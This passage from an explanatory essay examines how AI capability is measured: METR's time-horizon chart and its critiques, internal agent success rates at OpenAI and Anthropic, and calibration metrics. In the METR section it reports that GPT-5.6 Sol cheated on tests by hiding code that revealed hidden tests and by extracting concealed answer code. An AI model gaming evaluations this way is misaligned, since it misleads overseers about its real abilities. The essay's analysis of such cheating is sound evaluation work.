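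Doublings of the time horizon also don't always represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that each doubling of the time a human needs makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. He found that between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks are barely harder for models. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Much of the rise from GPT-4 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet falls in this easier range. If Fithian is right, later doublings represent more progress.

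### Three horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR (2026) had a different problem when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol before the model's June release. Sol often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, Sol hid code in its trial submissions that revealed the hidden tests. In another, it extracted concealed source code that gave the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had run in the same harness.

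Sol's 50% horizon depends on how METR scored the runs in which the model cheated. It was 11.3 hours if those runs counted as failures, about 71 hours if they were left out, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. Suppose a model attempts a long task ten times, with three honest successes, three cheating runs and four failures. Its success rate is 30% if the cheating runs count as failures, 43% if they are left out, and 60% if they count as successes.

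The highest of Sol's three horizons is about 24 times the lowest. With horizons doubling every 3.6 months, the whole field takes 16 months to improve that much. The higher two are also extrapolations, since the longest tasks in METR's original suite take people about 30 hours. The 270-hour figure is where the fitted curve reaches 50% when extended, not a success rate anyone observed on tasks of that length. METR doesn't regard the figures as robust.

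Counting cheats as successes is the hardest choice to defend in a claim about what Sol can do, because a model that finds the answer key hasn't shown that it can do the work. Counting them as failures may be too harsh, since Sol might have solved some of those tasks honestly if it had been unable to cheat. Leaving them out assumes that Sol would have done as well on those runs as on the others. If Sol cheats mostly when it is stuck, the remaining runs are the easier ones and the estimated horizon will be too long.

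METR could learn more by closing the loopholes and running the same tasks again. METR thinks the wording of the prompts can also influence how often a model cheats. Any cheating that the reviewers miss counts as an honest success. OpenAI gave METR access to Sol's raw reasoning, which should make cheating easier to spot, but OpenAI also had to approve METR's summary before publication.

### Too few long tasks

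To find a model's 50% point, METR needs some tasks that the model usually solves and some that it usually doesn't. It has few tasks that the strongest models usually fail.

Suppose a model solves 60% of 31 tasks that each take people about ten hours. The standard error is about 9 percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly be from 43% to 77%. With a slope of 0.6, the horizon at the top of that range is nearly six times the horizon at the bottom. Roughly this happened with Opus 4.6, whose interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. According to Lee, David Rein of METR stressed at the time how noisy the estimate was.

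METR agrees with this objection and has mostly responded by adding tasks. The January expansion lowered the upper end of Opus 4.5's interval from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. But in its progress report for February, METR (2026) called the expanded suite nearly saturated. When it added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with those tasks. The November suite, which has longer tasks, is the latest attempt to make the tests hard enough to measure new models.

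### Whose hours?

METR had measured how long people took on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in the January suite, and estimated the times for the other 26. Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, calls the people it did measure an exceedingly small and biased sample of the researchers' own peers.

METR says the people it times are skilled professionals in the relevant fields, and that its times are more likely too long than too short. The people it hires start each task without prior context, as a new employee or freelancer would, while someone who works on the same code every day needs much less time. Kwa and colleagues tested this on a small set of real changes to METR's own software, and found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. At those ratios, a task that takes a contractor eight hours might take a maintainer between 27 minutes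 and 1 hour 36 minutes. METR therefore advises readers to think of a two-hour horizon as two hours of a newcomer's work.

Averaging only the successful attempts has the opposite effect. In the original study, only 286 of the 558 human attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks succeeded. Someone who gives up after ten hours has shown that the task would take them more than ten hours, but the average excludes that evidence.

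ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, estimated how much this matters. Accounting for failed attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. If METR's testers were all faster or slower than typical skilled people, by as much as individuals usually differ, the horizons would be off by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant of the analysis. That makes sense, because if every task really takes people twice as long as METR thinks, every model's horizon doubles and the trend line keeps its slope.

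One error could change the slope. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, those tasks would look shorter than they are, and METR would underestimate both the horizons of the strongest models and the rate of growth. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this without more data and has asked METR for it.

Soon after the chart first appeared, Gary Marcus called the use of human time as a measure of difficulty a flawed premise. In *The latest AI scaling graph*, he praises the care that went into METR's tasks but rejects generalizing from them to any task of a given length. He pointed out that models still struggled to circle the r's in "strawberry", which takes a person a few seconds. The mixed results for GPT-5 partly support him. Human time predicts success fairly well over a large set of tasks but quite badly for a single one.

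### Tidy software tasks

METR's chart mainly covers software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR's follow-up work on other fields found similar exponential growth but very different horizons, and METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. A model with a 12-hour horizon on METR's tasks might therefore manage only a few minutes in another field. This seriously limits the chart as evidence of general capability, and adding longer software tasks won't fix that.

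The tasks are also tidier than most work, with clear instructions and an automatic scorer. They don't involve other people or agents, and few of them limit the solver's resources or can be ruined by a single mistake. METR's tasks therefore test the ability to recover from errors in a setting where recovery is unusually easy. An agent can edit code that fails a test and try again, but it can't take back the wrong contract after sending it to a customer.

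Kwa and colleagues checked whether this tidiness makes the models look more capable than they are. They rated the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as whether a task is novel or its environment changes while the agent works. Among tasks of the same length, models did worse on the messier ones, but over time they improved about as fast on messier tasks as on tidier ones. METR therefore replies that models may do worse on messy work than the chart suggests, but that the trend probably isn't an artefact of tidy tasks.

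This is reasonable, but even the messier tasks in that comparison had automatic scorers. METR later found that agents' results drop substantially when the scoring covers the whole piece of work instead of just the automatic tests. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* goes further and argues from success rates inside AI companies that the chart greatly overstates what agents can do there.

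### Why 50%?

Critics of the chart have said from the start that a 50% success rate is a low bar. METR also publishes 80% horizons and says that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates, so the choice of threshold affects the level much more than the trend. That holds over the whole series but not for every new model. When Opus 4.5 set a record at 50%, its 80% horizon of 27 minutes was about the same as that of older models.

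Measuring horizons at success rates much higher than 80% is difficult. In the worked example, the 99% horizon is about a minute and a half, so METR would need many tasks of around that length, and timing people on them reliably would be hard. Faulty tasks would also dominate the result, since one impossible task in 50 is enough to keep a model that doesn't cheat below 99%. When METR revised its suite in January, it removed 15 of the original 170 tasks and changed the definitions of 40 more, generally because the instructions were confusing, the task was easy to cheat at, or the scoring had errors. With that many faulty tasks, a 99% horizon on the old suite would have depended more on flaws in the tasks than on the models' abilities.

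A 50% horizon is much less sensitive to this, because a few faulty tasks hardly move the middle of the curve. It is sensible to use it for comparing models, but it is a poor guide to which tasks someone can safely hand to an agent without checking the result.

### What it costs to time people

The original study used over 800 human attempts, which took 2,529 hours. Suppose METR wanted to add 30 tasks that each take a person one working month, or 167 hours, and to time three successful attempts at each. If half of the attempts fail, as they did on the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, and a failed attempt lasts as long as a successful one, each task would need six people and about 1,000 hours. All 30 would take about 30,000 hours, or 12 times as long as the original study's attempts. At an assumed $100 an hour, they would cost about $3 million.

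Timing a person on a month-long task takes a month, whatever the budget. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, the best model's horizon grows by about a fifth in that month. The cost of timing people on tasks near the limit of what models can do rises in proportion to the horizon, so at the current pace it would increase tenfold in a year.

Estimating the times is far cheaper, and METR already does this for most of its longest tasks. It could test its estimators on shorter tasks whose times it has measured. Random errors would partly cancel out over many tasks, but a consistent tendency to overestimate long tasks would make the strongest models' horizons look longer than they are. METR would still have to pay people to finish a few of the month-long tasks to find out whether its estimators have that tendency.

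## Open-ended projects and records of real work

METR's tasks come with automatic scorers, but most work doesn't. A program can check whether code passes its tests, but somebody has to read a research paper to decide whether it is good. Lee points out that in ordinary jobs it may be unclear what needs doing, the goal may change halfway through, and people may disagree about whether the finished work is good.

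Human judges also need time to find errors. OpenAI released its large collection of mathematical results on 6 October 2026. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026), the company withdrew three manuscripts the next day because a sign error undermined an argument and the work that depended on it. It revised 14 others that day and more later in the month. Because careful reading takes so long, studies of open-ended work tend to cover very few cases.

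### Research judged by experts

One way to test research ability is to give agents the questions behind unpublished papers and ask the papers' authors to judge the results. The agents can't have memorized the answers, and the judges are experts on the questions.

These judges are hard to fool because they have just worked on the question themselves and know it as well as anyone. But they may undervalue an approach that differs from their own. Mixing the agents' papers with human ones and hiding who wrote each one would help correct for this.

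Such a study may cover only two or three papers, and two rejections would be weak evidence of how often agents fail. If half of an agent's papers were good enough, two papers would still both be rejected a quarter of the time. Even if 75% were good enough, both would be rejected once in 16 tries.

METR's November 2026 update, by Kinniment and colleagues, included tasks that require judgment. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

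Newsroom America, summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations from the first task useful. The same summary quotes METR as rating newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. These reports seem to conflict, but both can be true if a design can clear the bar without being one that METR would want to use. The quoted verdicts are safer to rely on because they are METR's own words, and they show an improvement that the statement about usefulness leaves out. Matt Putz of METR expects that trends on such hard-to-check tasks will remain difficult to establish.

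Earlier in the year, METR (2026) gave agents eight open-ended challenges, which ranged from hacking METR's infrastructure to working out how to mimic sunlight. The agents did significantly worse on challenges that required strategic judgment, stealth or predicting what an opponent would do. On MirrorCode, a benchmark in which agents recreate a complex program without seeing its source code, agents could complete tasks that would take people weeks. The contrast fits the idea that agents do better when they can check their own progress, but eight challenges are too few to rule out other explanations.

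### Useful ideas and original ones

Some open-ended projects produce a result that a computer can measure, though people still have to judge the ideas. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible. Since May 2024 they have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes, in 82 recorded improvements.

The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that METR used the speedrun to compare what people and agents spend to achieve the same improvement. METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and had Opus 4.6 estimate the work behind each record. Both methods gave roughly 16 hours of human work per 1% gain in speed, or about $2,500 at an assumed $150 an hour. METR stresses that the number is very uncertain. The contributors said most of the time went into ideas that failed.

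Six models then started from a record set in March 2026, each with up to $10,000 per run for computing and operating costs. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 turned out to be random noise. GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. At the human rate, a 1.5% gain would cost about $3,750.

The project's maintainer estimated that the project could in principle use about 70% of the agents' ideas, but he found many of them unoriginal. Counting usable ideas would therefore give the agents a much better score than counting original ones. The agents also joined late, after people had found the easier improvements, so their small gains don't show that agents would have done badly in 2024.

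### Paid freelance projects

The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) uses jobs that clients had paid people to do. Researchers at Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety collected 240 projects from freelancers, in fields such as architecture, product design, video animation and data analysis. Half of the projects had taken the freelancer more than about 11 hours. An agent gets the same written brief and files, and evaluators compare its work with the freelancer's. The main score is the share of projects in which a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least as good.

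In the first results, from October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 6 of the 240 projects (2.5%). All the agents tested are now out of date, so the score is a baseline for measuring progress but a poor guide to what current systems can do.

Success on these projects would be better evidence of general capability than success on METR's software tasks, because the projects cover many trades. Another advantage is that the price and the freelancer's hours come from a real job. The main score gives an agent no credit for getting nine-tenths of an architectural drawing right, although a client might gladly pay someone to finish the rest.

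### OpenAI's records of its own research

Companies that build AI agents also use them, and their records cover a far wider range of requests than a panel of experts could judge. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* gave estimates of how often coding agents complete research tasks at the company without help:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
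| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The rates vary widely with the kind of work. Agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but on 35% of those that involved launching one. They succeeded on 25% of tasks involving code for inference and serving, the software that runs a finished model for its users. A Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), also gives rates of 72% for answering technical questions and 29% for building the environments in which models train or take tests. Such differences within one company's research, where all the work involves the same few subjects, are a reason to doubt that any single success rate describes an agent's ability at "research", let alone at work in general.

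OpenAI explained its method in an earlier report, *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September. The company used an "agentic classifier", an AI agent that sorts tasks into successes and failures. The company grouped the tasks by an estimate of how long a person would need and left out every task whose outcome was uncertain. The November figures come from an updated version of this method.

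Leaving out the uncertain tasks can distort the success rate considerably. Suppose 100 tasks include 40 clear successes, 40 clear failures and 20 that the classifier can't label. The reported rate is 50%, but the true rate could be from 40% to 60%. Tasks with a clear outcome are also likely to be tidier, which would make the agents look better than they are.

A classifier can be wrong about the tasks it does decide. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, work that appears finished can contain mistakes that take people considerable effort to correct. If nobody had found the mistakes when the classifier ran, it could have counted the task as a success.

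The September and November figures also measure different things. The September report included successes that needed human help, and over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had at least one intervention. The November rates are for tasks that agents complete on their own.

Estimated times may be less of a problem than they sound. Epoch AI reports that METR compared language models' estimates of human working time with people's estimates and found them consistently within a factor of 2 to 3 of each other. But METR's models read full transcripts of the work, so the result may not carry over to another company's method. The comparison was also between two sets of estimates, and measured times might differ from both.

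### A success rate and a change of habits

Researchers choose which tasks to give an agent, and OpenAI warns that changes in those choices could explain part of the rise since March. For example, at OpenAI's own success rates for each kind of task, agents would succeed 52% of the time on an even mix of monitoring and inference code. If researchers learned to use agents mainly for monitoring, and the mix became 80% monitoring and 20% inference code, the overall rate would rise to about 68%, even though the agents hadn't improved at either kind of work.

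The bias can also go the other way. As agents improve, researchers may trust them with vaguer or harder requests of the same estimated length, which lowers the success rate and hides some of the improvement. OpenAI's September report found that researchers were increasingly delegating higher-level and longer tasks. It isn't clear which effect was larger between March and October. Rerunning the March requests with October's agents would remove both effects.

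Researchers may also value an agent that fails more often than it succeeds. If a task would take a person three hours, and checking the agent's attempt takes 20 minutes, a 46% success rate saves about an hour per task on average ($0.46 \times 180 - 20 \approx 63$ minutes). In an internal survey, 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with OpenAI's newest internal model to working with a mid-career engineer and a 2024 model, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). This is good evidence that the agents are useful, but it doesn't show that they can replace the engineer, because a researcher was still in charge under both options.

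OpenAI also asked researchers where their ideas had come from. For GPT-6 Astra, they credited people with all the central ideas they named. For GPT-6.2 Astra, some researchers who worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited it with key insights. Another said the main idea was his own but had worked well only after Codex suggested a change. These accounts depend on memory and on how generously people share credit, but they are among the few records of who had an idea rather than who carried it out.

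### Another company's figures

Anthropic reports that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. "Leading" means completing most of a task from a broad request, under human supervision. The figure is a share of all the work, with tasks weighted by human working time, and it relies partly on ratings that Claude produced. OpenAI's 46% is a success rate on delegated tasks. If agents succeeded on every task they received but received only a tenth of the work, OpenAI's measure would give 100% and Anthropic's about 10%.

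METR examined Anthropic's records and published an assessment on 5 November. It found that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined benchmark tasks at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and judged that help from AI probably explained most of the increase. The Rundown AI notes that this wasn't a controlled experiment and that Anthropic had redacted much of the evidence METR found most informative. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano think higher spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration. Outside readers can't easily choose between these explanations without the redacted evidence.

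### Naam's comparison

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the technology writer Ramez Naam bases his case against METR's chart on 80% time horizons drawn from company records. He puts the horizon for OpenAI's internal tasks at about 16 minutes, after raising the success rates to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faults in the agents' tools. For Google, which published a similar chart for a single period when it released Gemini 4 Argon, he gets about nine minutes.

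He compares these with horizons extrapolated from METR's results using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Among the models METR has tested, every five-point increase on the index was associated with roughly a doubling of the 80% horizon. The extrapolated horizons are about nine hours, 33 times as long as OpenAI's, and about six hours, 41 times as long as Google's.

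An 80% horizon of 16 minutes is compatible with agents completing nearly half of all two-to-four-hour tasks. It follows from fitting METR's logistic curve to OpenAI's two October rates. In log-odds, the scale the curve uses, the 46% rate for the shorter tasks is $\ln(0.46/0.54) \approx -0.16$ and the 35% rate for the longer tasks is $\ln(0.35/0.65) \approx -0.62$, so each doubling of task length lowers the log-odds by about 0.46. If a typical task in the shorter group takes 2.8 hours, the 50% horizon is about 2.2 hours. The 80% horizon is three doublings lower, at about 16 minutes.

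Naam needed an adjustment to reach 16 minutes, so agents probably fail on short tasks more often than this curve implies. Two points aren't enough to establish that, and the curve reaches 80% only when extrapolated well below the shortest of these tasks. But the curve does show how much the choice of success rate matters. The same calculation for March gives a 50% horizon of about 51 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 13 minutes. In seven months, the 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold, doubling about every five months, while the 80% horizon barely changed.

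This supports Naam's claim that the 80% horizon inside OpenAI has grown much more slowly than the extrapolations predict. It also shows that the claim depends on using the 80% horizon. The 50% horizon grew more slowly than the 3.6-month doubling that METR reported in November, but not drastically so.

### How much of the gap is real?

Part of Naam's 33-fold gap comes from extrapolation. The longest 80% horizon he cites from METR's own chart is 4 hours, for Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026, which is 15 times OpenAI's 16 minutes. That ratio is probably too low for October, because newer models would presumably do better on METR's tasks, but it uses a measured horizon instead of an extrapolated one.

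METR's hours also measure how long a task takes someone new to the code, and its contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers on the same changes. If OpenAI's estimates are for a researcher who knows the code, a task estimated at 16 minutes could take a contractor between 1 hour 20 minutes and 4 hours 48 minutes. That would shrink the 33-fold gap to roughly 2-fold to 7-fold. If the estimates are for a skilled outsider, the gap remains 33-fold. Naam accepts that METR expected a difference of up to tenfold, but replies that the gaps are larger than that.

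When METR counted cheating runs as failures, GPT-5.6 Sol had a 50% horizon of 11.3 hours, about five times the 2.2 hours from the fitted curve. Familiarity with the code might explain the whole difference, if a contractor new to the code takes five times as long as a researcher who knows it. However, OpenAI's staff had newer models by October.

Ambiguous requests affect the 80% horizon much more than the 50% one. METR removes tasks that turn out to be impossible, but a researcher may ask for something that nobody could deliver, and the agent then fails whatever its ability. If a tenth of all requests are like this, an agent has to succeed on 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. Dividing OpenAI's success rates by the share of requests that someone could fulfil, and fitting the curve again, gives these 80% horizons:

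| Requests nobody could fulfil | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |
| 10% | 15 minutes | 26 minutes |
| 20% | 19 minutes | 44 minutes |

Even if 20% of requests were impossible, the October horizon would be well short of nine hours, so bad requests can't explain the whole gap. They could explain much of the slow growth, because assuming the same share in both months makes the 80% horizon more than double between March and October instead of growing by about a quarter. But the correction is limited as evidence of ability at work, because most jobs involve dealing with unclear requests, and a good employee would ask what the researcher meant.

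The mix of models may also lower the company figures. METR tests one model at a time and highlights the best, whereas staff use whatever is available, which can include older or cheaper models. In August, OpenAI restricted Astra to research environments with higher security, which may have kept its strongest model out of some everyday work. Researchers are also unlikely to delegate a ten-minute job that would take five minutes to explain, so the short tasks in the records may be unusually awkward.

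According to Newsroom America, people disagree about how to interpret the gap between OpenAI's internal results and METR's. These corrections don't settle the size of the gap, but each one narrows it, and together they could plausibly reduce it from 33-fold to single digits. Naam's conclusion that the chart is a poor guide to what an agent can do reliably at work still holds, because someone who delegates a task depends on the agent's actual success rate, whatever causes the failures.

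OpenAI could measure the gap more directly with a random sample of requests from its records. One agent would attempt them all, including those researchers would normally keep for themselves. Researchers would judge the results without knowing whether a person or an agent did the work, and the company would time both a colleague and an outside contractor on each task. A few hundred tasks of two to four hours would cost far less than METR's month-long ones, and comparing the two sets of human times would show how much of the difference comes from knowing the code.

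## Whether a system knows when it is right

An agent that succeeds on 46% of its tasks would be far more useful if it could tell its user which ones it got right, because otherwise someone has to check them all. Researchers can test this ability by asking a model how confident it is in each answer and comparing its confidence with how often it is correct.

### Measuring calibration

A system is calibrated when its confidence matches its results. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares this to weather forecasting. When a calibrated forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain, it rains on about 30% of those days, and the same holds for every other percentage.

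Suppose a model gives ten answers, states 90% confidence in each, and gets six right. Its confidence exceeds its success rate by 30 percentage points, a difference called the calibration gap. Ten answers are a small sample, but a model that was right 90% of the time would get six or fewer right in only about one in 80 tests.

A model may be too confident about some answers and not confident enough about others, and the two errors can cancel out in the average. To prevent this, researchers sort the answers into groups with similar confidence, find the gap in each group, and average the gaps:

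$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{confidence}_b - \text{accuracy}_b\bigr|$$

This is the expected calibration error, where $N$ is the number of answers and $n_b$ is the number in group $b$. In the example, all ten answers fall into one group, so the error is 0.30.

The Brier score looks at each answer separately. A right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. The score is the average squared difference between this outcome $o_i$ and the stated confidence $p_i$:

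$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability that an answer is right and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. Suppose a model states 90% confidence in each of ten answers and gets six right. Each right answer adds $0.1^2 = 0.01$ and each wrong one adds $0.9^2 = 0.81$, so the score is $3.30/10 = 0.33$. The model would have done better by stating 50% every time, which always gives 0.25.

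If the model had assigned 60% confidence to every answer, its Brier score would have been 0.24 and its calibration gap zero. But its right and wrong answers would have had the same confidence, so a user with time to check only four answers wouldn't know which to check.

Another model might give 80% confidence to five answers, four of which are right, and 40% to the other five, two of which are right. It is also calibrated, but its user knows which five answers to check first. Discrimination is the ability to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. Researchers often measure it with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. An AUROC of 0.5 means no discrimination.

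| Stated confidence | Calibration gap | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% for all ten | 30 points | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 60% for all ten | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| 80% for five, 40% for five | 0 | 0.20 | 0.71 |

The Brier score reflects both calibration and discrimination, and lower scores are better. If a model's real chance of being right is $p$ and it reports $q$, its expected score is $p(1-p) + (q-p)^2$, so it scores best on average when it reports its real chance, $q = p$.

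### Early results, and what training does to them

According to *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026), Kadavath and colleagues found in 2022 that larger language models were reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions and could evaluate their own answers. This was early evidence that a model has some usable information about what it knows.

Training after pretraining can damage a model's calibration. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's charts comparing the probability GPT-4 gave each option on multiple-choice questions with how often that option was right. The model was well calibrated after pretraining but much less so after reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good responses.

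Kalai and colleagues explain why pretraining tends to produce calibration. In pretraining, a model assigns probabilities to possible continuations of a text and is penalized for giving the actual continuation a low probability. If its high probabilities were consistently too high, scaling them down would improve its training score, so training tends to correct the error. Reinforcement learning that rewards good responses doesn't necessarily correct this error.

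Calibration errors are hard to compare over time because they depend on how difficult the test is. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a set of 2,500 expert-level academic questions. Artificial Analysis now lists it as a legacy test and instead uses HLE-Diamond, a revised set of 1,000 questions. Suppose a model states 90% confidence in every answer. If it gets 10% right, its calibration gap is 80 points. If a later version still states 90% every time but gets 68% right, Opus 5.5's score on HLE-Diamond, the gap is 22 points.

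The error has fallen by almost three quarters, although the later version is no better than the first at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones. A falling calibration error on HLE is therefore good evidence of better self-knowledge only if discrimination has also improved, or if the error falls on questions that are equally difficult for both models.

### Why ordinary marking rewards guessing

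In May 2025, Kalai and his co-authors asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. Researchers call plausible falsehoods like these hallucinations.

Kalai and colleagues argue that the way researchers mark tests encourages models to guess. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know". A guess might earn a point and can't lose one, so the best strategy is always to guess. They looked at ten popular benchmarks, including HLE, and found that nine used this kind of marking. The tenth, WildBench, gives some credit for admitting ignorance, but possibly less than for a decent answer that contains a falsehood.

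The model from the first section that could answer 160 of 200 questions and flipped a coin for the rest would score about 180. If it answered "I don't know" to the other 40, it would score 160 and rank below an otherwise identical model that guessed.

The remedy is to take points off for wrong answers and tell the model how confident it should be before it answers. If the threshold is $t$, a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points. A model whose chance of being right is $p$ then expects

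$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

points from answering, which is more than zero only when $p$ is greater than $t$. At a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer costs 3 points. (The paper's text says 2, but its formula gives 3.) A 50% guess then loses $0.5 \times 3 - 0.5 \times 1 = 1$ point on average, so the model should say "I don't know". With this marking, the model that flips coins would expect to get $180 - 3 \times 20 = 120$ points, while its honest copy would still get 160.

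Several national exams, including older versions of the American SAT, have used such penalties. Kalai and colleagues want the threshold written into the instructions, because otherwise two models may differ in how often they answer only because they assume different penalties for a mistake. Evaluators could also run the same questions at several thresholds. A well-calibrated model should answer fewer questions as the threshold rises, and at a threshold of 90%, fewer than one in ten of its answers should be wrong.

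The argument about incentives is sound, but it doesn't show how much of the problem comes from marking. Kalai and colleagues don't train one model under each marking scheme and compare them, and developers can reward models for honesty however public benchmarks are marked.

### AA-Omniscience

AA-Omniscience, one of the private tests in the Artificial Analysis index, does penalize wrong answers. The original version, described in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. An AI agent wrote the questions from authoritative sources and filtered out ambiguous or overly easy ones. Models must answer from memory, without tools. One question is how much heat a ton of coal coke gives off, to one decimal place.

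If $c$ is the number of right answers, $i$ the number of wrong ones, $p$ the number that are partly right and $a$ the number of questions the model declined to answer, the score is

$$\text{OI} = 100 \cdot \frac{c - i}{c + p + i + a}$$

The score runs from -100 to 100. A wrong answer subtracts as many points as a right one adds, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of 50%.

Claude 4.1 Opus had the best score at the launch in November 2025, with 4.8. It got 36% of the questions right, so it must have got about 31% wrong. GPT-5 got 39% right but gave wrong answers to 81% of the rest, or about 49% of all questions, so its score by the formula was about -10. Despite getting slightly more questions right than Claude, GPT-5 scored lower because it was much worse at declining to answer when it would have been wrong.

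Only three of the 36 models scored above zero, so a program that declined every question would have come fourth. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this weakness but note that every model attempted at least 42% of the questions. The models were told to answer only if they were confident, and that declining was better than being wrong. A model that took "confident" to mean 90% sure would have missed points by declining questions it was 60% or 70% sure of, which is the problem with unstated thresholds that Kalai and colleagues describe.

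By late 2026 the best reported score was 54, for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. This was on version 1.1, so the rise from 4.8 partly reflects a change in the test. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) takes the score to mean that Carbon is the least likely model to hallucinate, but a high score could come from knowing more facts. Compare two invented models:

| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Score at penalty 1 | Score at penalty 3 |
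|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model P | 77% | 23% | 0% | 54 | 8 |
| Model Q | 60% | 6% | 34% | 54 | 42 |

Model P never replies that it doesn't know. Model Q does so for most of the questions it can't answer, which makes it clearly the better choice for a user who needs to avoid mistakes. The score alone doesn't show which of them Carbon resembles. Artificial Analysis also defines a hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model didn't get fully right. This rate would be 100% for P and 15% for Q, so it distinguishes them much better than the score does.

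### Agents that predict their own success

A model answers a factual question in one step, but an agent predicting whether it can fix a bug has to judge a series of steps it hasn't taken yet.

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, first asked models to predict their success on 1,140 short programming tasks. Every model was overconfident. Most models' predictions distinguished the tasks they would solve from those they would fail somewhat better than chance. Newer and larger models were generally no better at this, although the Claude models improved from one generation to the next.

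In a second experiment, the models were offered nine programming contracts in a row and could accept or decline each one. A success earned $1 and a failure cost $1. The researchers chose the tasks so that a model could do half of them. Accepting everything would therefore earn nothing on average, and perfect judgment would earn 50 cents per contract offered. After each accepted contract, the model learned whether it had succeeded.

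GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly everything and earned about nothing. Claude Sonnet 3.5 became more selective, accepting about half by the fifth contract, and its profits rose. It had some ability to tell possible tasks from impossible ones from the start, and that ability didn't improve, but it had been too confident to use it. For example, a model that accepts the more promising half of the contracts and succeeds on 70% of those earns 20 cents per contract offered.

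Barkan and colleagues also found that the models' decisions made sense given the chances of success the models stated. The bad decisions came from errors in those estimates.

In the third experiment, models worked on tasks from SWE-bench Verified and gave a new estimate after each tool call. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they went on, even though they were learning more about the task. Only four of the ten models were significantly better at telling success from failure at the end than at the start.

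Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, tested newer models on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro. For each task, one agent wrote a fix and another agent, running on the same model, estimated the chance that it was correct:

| Model | Predicted success after reading the fix | Actual success | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.58 |
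| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.55 |

The estimates were much too high and were a poor guide to which fixes worked. For all three models, agents that saw only the task and the code, before anyone had written a fix, were slightly better at predicting which tasks would be solved, though the differences could be due to chance. In one case, such an agent gave a task a 45% chance of success because it required an exact setting name that was hard to find. The reviewing agent read a neat-looking fix and gave it 82%, but the fix failed.

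Flaws in the test partly explain these gaps. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro are broken, and an agent can't predict a failure caused by a faulty hidden check. If no agent could pass the broken tasks, GPT-5.2-Codex's 35% success rate would rise to 50% on the sound ones ($35/70$), and its gap would shrink from 38 points to about 23. Gemini's would shrink from 55 to about 46. Some broken tasks are too easy rather than impossible, so the real correction is probably smaller. The reviewing agents also couldn't run code, and a programmer who had to judge a fix just by reading it would make mistakes too.

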